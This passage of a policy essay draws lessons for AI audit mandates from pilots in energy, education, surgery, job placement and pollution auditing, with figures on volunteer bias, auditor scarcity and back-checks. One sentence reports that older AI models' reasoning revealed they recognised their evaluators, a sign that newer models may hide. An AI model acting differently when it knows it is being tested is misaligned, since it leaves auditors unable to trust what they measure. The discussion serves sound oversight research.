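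Counting only the repairs to the audited product would be the same mistake in an AI pilot. The developer might have taken engineers off another product to make those repairs, or might have fixed the same flaws a month later without the audit.

Selective publication is also likely in AI evaluation, although nobody has measured it as thoroughly. A research team whose new audit method finds nothing has little to publish, and a company that pays for a private test can usually keep a bad result to itself. Larger pilots and a public register of every pilot would help. Neither would have stopped Opower's first sites from overstating later results, since its trials were already very large and Allcott had the results of all 111.

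### Companies that volunteer for an AI audit

Volunteers may be better prepared than other companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether their public documents showed them keeping promises about safety, security and openness. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6 per cent. The study covered only volunteers, and its scores reflect what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Still, early joiners seem to differ from later ones, as they did at Opower, and companies that would not sign may be even less prepared.

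Using well-prepared companies in a pilot could make it overstate or understate what audits achieve elsewhere. A safety team that is ready to act on the findings makes the audit look more effective, but it may already have fixed most of the flaws, leaving the audit little to add. If companies resemble the people in the nudge trials, audits will achieve the most at companies that mean well but haven't yet done the work, and less at those that are already diligent or are hostile.

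Innes and Sam (2008) studied a voluntary American scheme for cutting pollution and found evidence that firms joined because they expected regulators to inspect them less. Firms were also more likely to join in states with many environmentalists, much as utilities were. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) describes research by Michael Lenox on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own voluntary scheme, which found that members reduced pollution more slowly than the industry as a whole. If AI companies volunteer for similar reasons, a pilot may include some of the worst firms, and its results may be too pessimistic about the others.

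Companies that volunteer for an audit can also choose which product to submit. Utilities began with the customers who could save the most, but a company that wants a good audit report has reason to submit the product with the fewest problems, in which even an excellent auditor will find little. On the other hand, volunteers tend to give auditors better access. A company that invites researchers in, as the hiring-software firm pymetrics did, or a developer that agrees to outside testing of a new model, will probably answer questions that a reluctant company would refer to its lawyers.

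Finally, volunteering can bring a reward that disappears under a mandate. In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied British private companies after financial audits became optional. Companies that continued to be audited received better credit ratings, although Lennox and Pittman found no change in the assurance the audits provided. These companies had shown lenders that they were willing to be audited, which they could not do while audits were compulsory. If customers in a pilot trust the audited AI companies more, some of that trust may likewise come from the companies' decision to volunteer, and a legal duty would remove it.

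These differences can make a tool look better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose a typical volunteer's system has 10 flaws, of which the auditor finds 8 and the company repairs 6. A company that is required to be audited has 40 flaws and is less helpful, so the auditor finds 20 and the company repairs 8. The share of flaws repaired falls from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, but the number repaired per audit rises from 6 to 8. If the second company repaired only 4, both measures would be worse.

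A regulator could measure the bias by choosing companies at random from all those the law will eventually cover and requiring them to undergo the audit a year before the rest. Unlike the organisers of the job-training evaluation, the regulator would not have to accept refusals. If the auditors and the rules on access were the same as for the earlier volunteers, comparing the two groups' results would show how unusual the volunteers had been.

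## Smaller classes in California: a statewide programme and the supply of qualified people

Scarcity did not contribute to Opower's weaker later results, because it could write to millions of households without running short of supplies. A programme that relies on skilled people, however, can change the labour market it hires from. In 1996 California offered schools money for smaller classes, and within two years they had created 25,000 teaching posts. Many of these went to people with no experience or no full teaching certificate. Pupils still gained, but the novice teachers offset part of the benefit, an effect that the best-known experiment on class size could not have revealed.

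### From Tennessee to California

That experiment was Project STAR in Tennessee, which began in the 1985–86 school year. Its organisers randomly assigned pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17, ordinary classes of 22 to 25, or ordinary classes with a teacher's aide. In *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, Krueger (1997) found that pupils' scores rose by about 4 percentile points in their first year in a small class and by about one more point in each later year. Minority pupils and those on free lunches gained more. The aides made little difference. Some pupils switched class types and many left the experiment, so Krueger used several statistical methods to check how much this affected the results.

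STAR assigned teachers to classes at random. This made the classes comparable, but it also meant the study could not show what would happen if a whole state needed thousands more teachers at once.

California had the largest elementary classes in the country, averaging 29 pupils, and its fourth-graders had tied for last place in reading among 39 states. The official evaluation, *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), describes how a boom in tax revenue then made reform affordable. The state offered districts $650 for every pupil in a class of 20 or fewer, from kindergarten to third grade. State officials called this an incentive, not a mandate, but more than 90 per cent of schools had joined for first and second grade by 1998, and for kindergarten and third grade by 2000. The programme therefore affected the demand for teachers much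 as a legal duty would have.

In three years the number of teachers in these grades rose by 46 per cent, from 62,226 to 91,112. The share without full credentials rose from 1.8 per cent before the programme to 12.5 per cent in its second year. Schools in poor areas often struggled to find extra classrooms, so they started later, when other schools had already hired many of the certified teachers. By 2000–01 more than one in five teachers in the most disadvantaged schools lacked full credentials. The loss of experienced city teachers to suburban schools, which many people had feared, seems to have been a smaller problem. The share of first-grade teachers who had just changed schools rose from 7 to 11 per cent in the first year and later fell to 5 per cent.

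### What the new teachers cost

Bohrnstedt and Stecher could not establish whether the programme had raised test scores. By 2001 almost every school had joined, so there was no comparison group, and the state had introduced other reforms over the same period. A regulator who imposes an AI audit on every company at once will have the same difficulty measuring its effect.

Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, compared grades within the same school. For example, if third-grade classes shrank from 30 pupils to 20 while fourth-grade classes stayed the same size, they checked whether third-grade scores improved more than fourth-grade scores, after allowing for statewide trends. A local recession or a new principal would affect both grades, so its effect would cancel out in the comparison.

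They found that having ten fewer pupils per class raised a school's average score by roughly 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher, instead of one with at least two years' experience, lowered it by 0.10 and 0.07. A class that shrank by ten but got a first-year teacher was therefore no better off on average. Having a teacher without full certification lowered scores by less, about 40 per cent as much as having a first-year teacher in mathematics and a third as much in reading.

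Across the state the loss was much smaller, because most pupils did not have a novice teacher. If the share of novices rises by 7 percentage points and each one lowers a class's scores by 0.10 standard deviations, the average falls by only 0.007. Jepsen and Rivkin estimate that by 1997 smaller classes alone would have raised mathematics scores by 0.126 standard deviations, and that changes in teachers' experience and certification reduced this to 0.116, a loss of 8 per cent. By 2001, when more schools had joined and many novices had gained experience, the gain was 0.167 out of a possible 0.172, a loss of 3 per cent. In reading, the gain was 0.074 out of a possible 0.082 in 1997, and 0.099 out of 0.102 in 2001.

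These percentages may be too low. The 0.126 is close to the sum of the gains in second and third grade, whereas the loss seems to be for a single grade. On a like-for-like basis, the share lost would be about twice as large, roughly 16 per cent at first and 6 per cent later, which still leaves most of the benefit.

The loss was also uneven. In 1997 the remaining gain in mathematics was 0.131 in well-off schools and 0.099 in poor schools with mostly black or Hispanic pupils, though by 2001 the figures were close, at 0.169 and 0.160. An earlier version of Jepsen and Rivkin's paper, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, found that worse teaching had in some cases cancelled the whole benefit in schools with mostly black pupils. The Public Policy Institute of California (2002), which published some of their early work, reported that pupils in Los Angeles gained little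 and that some may have done worse. In the next five largest districts, scores rose more than in the state as a whole.

Experience and certification explain little of how good a teacher is, so rushed hiring might have lowered teacher quality in ways that staff records do not show. Jepsen and Rivkin checked whether teachers hired in years of heavy recruitment did worse than those hired in quieter years, and found no such pattern. But California had no statewide test until 1997–98, so they could not measure the first-year performance of teachers hired during the busiest period, which came earlier.

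In Tennessee, cutting kindergarten classes by seven pupils raised scores by 0.20 standard deviations, twice the gain in California from cutting classes by ten. The true gap is probably wider, because Jepsen and Rivkin measured gains against the spread of school averages, which is narrower than the spread of pupils' scores and so makes the Californian gain look larger. The comparison is rough because the tests and grades differed, but the measured changes in teachers account for little of the gap, so something else also seems to have gone wrong in California. Jepsen and Rivkin suggest that mixed-grade classes and a shortage of classrooms may have contributed. Bohrnstedt and Stecher found that schools took rooms from special education, music and childcare, and that some districts cut teacher training or libraries to cover their costs.

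### Job-placement help in France

The programme was meant to help pupils, but it took rooms from music and special education. A French experiment measured a similar harm to people outside a programme, which an ordinary trial would have missed. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied private agencies that helped young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Each client met a dedicated caseworker about once a week, and most of the agency's fee depended on the client finding a lasting job and keeping it.

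Such help may only get its clients jobs that other job seekers would otherwise have got. To test for this, Crépon and colleagues first randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets a share of eligible graduates who would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose the individuals. This let them compare graduates who were not offered help in areas with the programme to graduates in areas without it.

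After eight months, graduates offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same area who weren't. But the graduates not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas without the programme, according to J-PAL's summary. So those offered help were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than they would have been with no programme. After a year, the gap within areas had disappeared. In an ordinary trial, which compares people within the same area, the 2.5 points would have looked like a success.

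The displacement estimate is uncertain, as it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Losses should also have grown as more graduates in an area received help, but Crépon and colleagues could not detect this, perhaps because they had too little data. Displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce, as their theory predicts.

An AI pilot that takes skilled testers from other work could overstate its benefit in the same way. Suppose it recruits five people from developers' own safety teams, and they find 30 flaws. If they would have found 25 in their old jobs, and nobody replaces them, the pilot has added only 5. For simple audits with local auditors, researchers could measure this effect by auditing a different share of companies in each region. But specialists in frontier models work in what is close to a single international market, so there would be no unaffected region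 for comparison.

### How many people can test frontier models

The number of organisations that can test a frontier model depends on how thorough the test has to be. Almost anyone can run a public benchmark, but auditing a company's internal systems and decisions is much harder. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide such audits into four levels of assurance. They regard the first as the best of current practice. The second requires more private information and less reliance on what the company says. The third and fourth aim to rule out more and more deception by the company. They judge these two levels to be technically and organisationally out of reach for now, so no organisation can yet carry out such audits, and hiring alone would not change that.

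Even a less ambitious audit needs many kinds of expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team. A role without one goes unaudited, so if a developer had 20 roles, a team of 15 generalists might still leave some unexamined.

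The EU's AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In a parliamentary answer quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission said its AI safety unit had more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff. The counts may cover different dates or teams. Eight think tanks want the staff of 36 to grow to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders.

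Money is only part of the difficulty. The Commission already planned to hire another 53 people in late 2025, though some of them were to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, estimated that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had over 150 staff around the start of 2025. The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, at least two AI Office employees moved there in a single year, which helped Britain without increasing the total supply of qualified people.

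AI companies want many of the same people for their own safety teams and can generally pay more than a government. Public bodies do sometimes manage to hire them. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier developers, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hired the researcher Paul Christiano to lead its work on AI safety. Such hires improve public testing, but unless the companies find replacements, their own testing gets worse, which offsets part of the gain.

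### Thousands of simple audits or a few difficult ones

A mandate that covers thousands of employers may need no more labour than one that covers a handful of developers. If 5,000 employers each need a two-day bias audit, the work takes 10,000 days, or about 45 people working full-time for a year. If five developers each need a team of 20 for six months, the work takes 50 people working full-time for a year.

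A bias audit that compares selection rates is mostly arithmetic, and a firm could train a statistician or an accountant to do it fairly quickly. A shortage of people is therefore unlikely to be the main risk to such an audit. But most of the 50 people for the frontier audits would have to know how developers build and secure the most capable models, and many who know that already work for a developer.

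The harm from inexperienced auditors would also depend on the number of audits. Across thousands of audits, the effect on the average depends on how many auditors are new, as it did with teachers in California. If experienced auditors find 80 per cent of flaws and novices find 50 per cent, and novices do two-fifths of the audits, the average falls to 68 per cent. If only five developers are audited, the average matters less, because one weak team could miss a dangerous flaw in a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

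### Training and automation

California's record is the best reason to think that a shortage of evaluators would be temporary. The share of first-year teachers in second to fourth grade fell from 12 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2001. In mathematics, a second-year teacher's disadvantage was only about a fifth of a first-year teacher's. Demand for audits would likewise give people a reason to learn the work, and fees could rise to attract them. Starting pay for California's teachers rose no faster than the earnings of other young women with degrees, so the state filled its posts without making teaching noticeably better paid.

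But an AI auditor's methods may go out of date within months, whereas a teacher can reuse last year's lesson on fractions. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who was questioning them, but that this no longer happens with newer models. An auditor who had learned to look for those remarks would have to learn a new method. Experience should still help with interviewing staff and spotting gaps in a company's records, because those tasks change more slowly.

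Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting small organisations pool their specialists. Both proposals seem sensible, though in California a certificate predicted a teacher's results less well than a year of classroom experience did. An accreditation that requires supervised audits might therefore be more useful than one that requires an exam.

They also want auditors to automate their procedures wherever possible. This could save a lot of labour on tests that a program can run and score, although how far automated red-teaming can be trusted is a separate question. It would save less on work that needs people. Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to a company's staff, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. If software took over 70 per cent of the hours in an audit and experts did the rest, the same experts could handle about three times as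 many audits. That would make a large difference to a unit of 36 people, provided that the experts' hours per audit did not grow as the models became more complex.

A government can also spread out the demand for qualified people. California let every district start at once, and the poorest schools ended up with the least qualified teachers. If the state had begun with those schools and added others each year, those schools would have had first choice of the certified teachers. An audit mandate could similarly start with the developers whose models pose the greatest risk and add the rest as evaluators gain experience, though the developers added later would go unaudited until then.

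## Surgical checklists and school assessments: forms completed without the expected gains

Surgical safety checklists need almost no new staff, so they should be easier to extend than California's class-size reductions, which required hiring thousands of teachers. In a checklist pilot in eight hospitals, deaths after surgery fell by nearly half. When hospitals in the Canadian province of Ontario later had to publish how often they used such checklists, they reported near-perfect use, but deaths hardly changed. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, officials completed detailed assessments of schools, but pupils learned no more as a result. Both cases are closer to AI auditing than California's is, because surgical teams use the checklist to check their own work and the school programme was itself an evaluation.

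### The eight-hospital pilot

The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient, that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and that no sponge is missing. Everyone also gives their name and role, because teams that communicate well make fewer mistakes.

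*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, Manila, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

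Each hospital had a local researcher to lead the project, the backing of its managers and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. The study team told each local researcher where the hospital's practice fell short, and the lead investigators visited every site. The study covered only one to four operating rooms per hospital.

The study by Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group. They decided against assigning the checklist to some operating rooms at random, because habits would have spread to the others. They tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent. At one of the poorer hospitals, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 per cent, which could explain why wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. But at one hospital in a rich country, 94 per cent of patients had received all six steps before the checklist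 was introduced. That share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Better communication within the team may have helped there, or something unrelated to the checklist may have been improving.

### Ontario after compulsory reporting

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The rule did not require them to use one, but a hospital that didn't would have had to publish that fact. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers 101 hospitals, all of which had introduced a checklist by September 2010. The hospitals reported using it in 92 per cent of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98 per cent in every later period.

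Urbach and colleagues compared 109,341 operations before the checklist with 106,370 after it. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Either change could be due to chance.

The checklist may still have helped. The margin of error on deaths runs from a reduction of about a fifth to an increase of about 3 per cent, so the data rule out anything near the halving seen in the pilot but not a modest benefit. If the measured drop was real and the checklist caused it, a one-page form prevented about 60 deaths in those three months.

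### Possible reasons for the gap

Ontario's patients were at lower risk than the pilot's. About 61 per cent were day cases and a fifth of the operations were on eyes, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71 per cent, slightly above the pilot's, and it fell only to 1.58 per cent. For emergency operations it fell from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent. Neither fall was statistically significant. Ontario's figures also included deaths after discharge, so they aren't strictly comparable with the pilot's, but lower risk clearly can't explain most of the difference in how much death rates fell. Complications are harder to judge because trained people followed patients' charts in the pilot, whereas Ontario's figures came from administrative records, which may have hidden some improvement.

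A better version of this explanation is that well-run hospitals had less to learn from a checklist. In the pilot's four poorer hospitals, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. In the four richer ones they fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could be chance. De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) reviewed 25 studies in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* and reported that deaths fell significantly in three-quarters of those from developing nations and in none from developed ones. The contrast is less clear in their own table, which includes a Dutch hospital where deaths fell significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. The table also lists under Jordan the results of a pilot hospital that, according to Haynes and colleagues, was in a high-income country.

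The short observation period is a weaker explanation. Urbach and colleagues looked at the fourth to sixth months after each hospital introduced the checklist, and new habits may take longer than that to form. But the pilot counted outcomes from the checklist's first week and ended within a year. In Ontario, longer and shorter observation periods gave similar results.

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard who wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study, doubted the hospitals' compliance figures, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Interviews with 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario, support those doubts. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, including Urbach, conducted the interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014).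 They found that teams often skipped items, that people were absent or not listening, and that staff sometimes marked the checklist complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said "nurses are biased to mark it complete" because otherwise a manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead.

Most people invited to these interviews declined or never replied, so the answers show that false ticks occurred but not how often. Direct observation is better evidence. Hospitals in Colorado had reported that checklists were standard practice, but when trained team members recorded compliance in 854 operations at ten hospitals, it fell short of those reports (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). Nobody seems to have done the same across Ontario. Urbach and colleagues note that a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory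 completed it fully in only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths there fell steeply, but only among patients whose checklist was complete. This does not prove that proper use saves lives, because teams may skip the form when a patient is already dying. Urbach and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection explains much of the difference.

Box-ticking is unlikely to fully explain why the expected gains did not appear. Even in the pilot, staff missed at least one of the six safety steps for more than two-fifths of patients, yet the reported gains were large.

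Training may also have mattered. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals had some educational programme, but the province did not require teams to train together, and several Canadian interviewees said they had heard about the checklist through a letter or memo. Apart from the pilot, the studies with very large effects either included extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that covered the patient's care from admission to discharge. In some of those studies, the training may have produced most of the effect.

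A before-and-after comparison like the pilot's can't separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that improved at the same time, including the extra care people take when they know researchers are watching. Haynes and colleagues checked whether having an observer in the room affected the results and found that it didn't, but staff knew about the study either way. Only four of the 25 studies in the review by de Jager and colleagues had a comparison group observed over the same period. In one of these, from Britain, complications rose from 21.5 to 26.8 per cent after staff received teamwork training and the checklist, but fell slightly in the comparison group.

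Like the pilot, the Ontario study compared results before and after the checklist was introduced. Its advantage is that it included almost every hospital in the province. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after the checklist and three had significantly more. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have looked like a success, much as nudges did in academic journals.

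Most likely, the pilot overstated what the checklist could do, and Ontario then got less from it than it could have because of limited training and careless use. The data can't show how much each contributed to the gap between the pilot's results and Ontario's.

### Norway and Scotland

The best randomised evidence for the checklist comes from a Norwegian trial. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the programme, in random order. The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 in five surgical departments across two hospitals. No department used the checklist for the first three months, and then they started one at a time, three to four weeks apart. During the roll-out, a general improvement in the hospitals would have shown up both in departments that had started and in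 those that hadn't.

Complications fell from 19.9 to 12.4 per cent of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the fall in deaths came from the smaller hospital.

This study differed from Ontario's in three ways. The departments received standardised lectures and materials, and the staff did not know which outcomes the researchers were measuring. The nurses also recorded full use of the checklist in only 73 per cent of operations, which is much easier to believe than Ontario's 98 per cent. Another 613 checklists were partly completed and 207 were not used.

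The trial randomised only five departments, and the mix of operations differed between the groups compared. Orthopaedics made up 33 per cent of operations before the checklist and 55 per cent of those with a complete checklist, and orthopaedic patients have far fewer complications than heart patients. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a large benefit, but their adjusted analysis left out operations where staff had skipped all or part of the checklist. The complication rate in those operations works out at about 15 per cent, which is also well below the original 19.9 per cent. Using part of the checklist may still help, or some of the improvement may have had another cause.

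Scotland's national checklist programme coincided with a faster fall in deaths after surgery. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, summarises a study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) of over five million hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. According to the review, the death rate after surgery fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. The total relative fall was 36.6 per cent. Death rates did not improve in the same way among patients who did not have surgery, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation.

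The Scottish study followed patients for years instead of months, and it had a comparison group of a kind. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient-safety programme, so the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme. This may not matter much to a government that copies the whole programme and not just the checklist.

### School assessments in Madhya Pradesh

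Ontario's hospitals may have reported surgical checklists as complete when staff had not properly carried out the checks. In Madhya Pradesh, the school assessments took place and were informative, but they did not improve the schools.

Karthik Muralidharan and Abhijeet Singh's *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?* (2020) reports an experiment in which the state ran the programme in 1,774 randomly selected schools. Each school got a comprehensive assessment, detailed ratings and an improvement plan written for its own weaknesses, all of which education experts recommend. But the programme did not change anyone's incentives, and a school that ignored its plan faced no new consequences.

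Officials completed nearly all the assessments. Muralidharan and Singh found that the ratings were informative, so the assessors had not simply made up the scores. But the assessed schools did not run measurably better than schools outside the programme, and their pupils did not learn measurably more.

The programme expanded anyway, eventually covering more than 600,000 schools across India. People in government thought it was working. The figures they received covered completed assessments and plans, and by those measures it was doing very well. Muralidharan and Singh later compared matched pairs of schools in the state with and without the expanded version, and again found no gain in learning. Matching is weaker evidence than random selection, but the two results agree. In interviews, local officials said the programme had mainly given them more reports to write.

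The programme had no measurable effect to lose, so this was not a voltage drop caused by its size. A larger pilot or better assessors would probably not have helped. The government could have used its randomised trial as grounds to stop or redesign the programme, but it expanded the programme based on the paperwork.

### Records for an AI audit

In these cases, completing an evaluation did not guarantee that it was accurate or that anyone acted on the result. An AI regulator would need to record completion, accuracy and follow-up separately.

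A regulator can easily confirm that an audit was completed, because a signed report records the date, the model version and the tests the auditor ran. If a law covers ten developers and all ten file such a report, the regulator can announce full compliance. Surgical checklists in Ontario and school assessments in Madhya Pradesh also had high completion rates, but they did not bring the expected gains.

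The auditor would have to keep the raw logs (the exact inputs, the model's answers and the scores) to show that the audit was accurate, so that someone else could do a back-check by repeating some of the tests. Suppose a report lists 200 tests and a second evaluator repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If five have no log or give a clearly different result, about a quarter of the report's tests are unreliable, although with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. Back-checks matter most when auditors have a reason to please the organisation they audit, as the paid pollution auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat did. Back-checks are impossible when a report omits the data needed to repeat the calculation, as some published bias audits in New York do.

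The record of action is the developer's own log of changes. For each finding, it should list the person responsible, what they changed or why they decided not to, and the result of a retest on the version customers use. The retest is essential because a developer can mark a problem "resolved" without fixing it. In Madhya Pradesh, the first two records would have looked fine, and only this one would have shown the failure.

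A regulator would also do better to accept audits marked as incomplete, as the Norwegian researchers accepted 613 partly completed checklists, and to penalize only reports that fail a back-check. The Ontario surgeon said that a manager asked questions when a checklist was left blank, though presumably not when it was falsely ticked. If AI auditors get into trouble for writing "not tested" but not for passing a system carelessly, the regulator will receive many passes that it can't trust.

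## Pollution audits in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the auditor

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had more at stake than Ontario's nurses, who had little to gain from a false tick beyond avoiding awkward questions. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent when an experiment changed who chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work. The audits were already compulsory, so this case resembles an AI audit mandate more closely than a trial with volunteers does.

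### Strict rules and cheap audits

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped to fund the later experiment. In response, the state's High Court ordered yearly audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

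Under the rules, a private auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and wastewater, and sent a report to the Board. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The Board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close factories that filed none.

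Factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, while measuring everything properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. A teaching case from Harvard's HKS Case Program (2016) reports that the Board found many of the audits perfunctory and of little use for enforcement. In 2005 a group of factory owners sued unsuccessfully to end the programme, complaining that the Board never did anything with the reports.

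Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how inaccurate the audits were. They hired engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. One of the pollutants was soot and dust in boiler chimneys, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 73 per cent of factories were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and 7 per cent were above it. The colleges found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

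Unlike the auditors' readings, the back-checks did not cluster below the limit, as they would have if factories had been aiming for it or if officials had set it where most factories could just meet it. Auditors reported some factories as much dirtier than they were, presumably because inventing an unremarkable number was cheaper than measuring the real one. Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of back-check readings met the standard, and auditors falsely reported compliance for roughly another 29 per cent.

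### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 factories that the researchers judged subject to these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Most made textiles. In 2009 Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half the factories to a new audit system for two years, while the others kept choosing and paying their auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20 per cent of readings. The auditors knew about the back-checks, but in the first year nobody told them what would happen if they did badly.

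In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They averaged the results separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then combined the two averages:

Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2

Δ was 0 if every reading matched its back-check and negative if the auditor reported too little pollution overall. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000. A weakness of the formula was that an auditor could offset understating one pollutant by overstating another.

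At the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the factories' auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the accuracy of audits under the two systems.

### Less false reporting and less pollution

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of factories as just below the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

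Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come only from hiring more honest firms. This is encouraging for AI regulators, who will have few auditors to choose from.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they argue that those readings were genuine, citing the same factories' long records of violations.

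The factories that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The way the Board penalised violations probably explains both results. It rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity for exceeding the limit by less than half, but it made such threats more than 70 per cent of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit. Factories with small violations therefore faced little risk of punishment, even after an honest audit. An AI audit would similarly give a developer little reason to fix a flaw that the regulator never punishes.

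About 30 per cent of factories did not file the legally required audit report in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that. Among the factories that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller and could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues suspect that some of the dirtiest factories under the old system avoided filing, so a regulator that looked only at the reports it received would have missed them.

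### Why the parts are hard to separate

The new system combined random assignment of auditors, higher fees, back-checks and pay for accuracy at every factory, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. With only 473 factories, testing each change separately would have produced very uncertain results.

The parts also depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better work. If factories still chose their auditors, the threat of back-checks would have to outweigh the business auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. And if randomly assigned auditors were paid too little to cover the cost of taking measurements, they would still have a reason to make them up.

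The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after allowing for earlier trends. Duflo and colleagues attribute this rise to the accuracy pay. But auditors also received new assignments that year and saw how their first year's readings would have scored, which could explain some of the rise.

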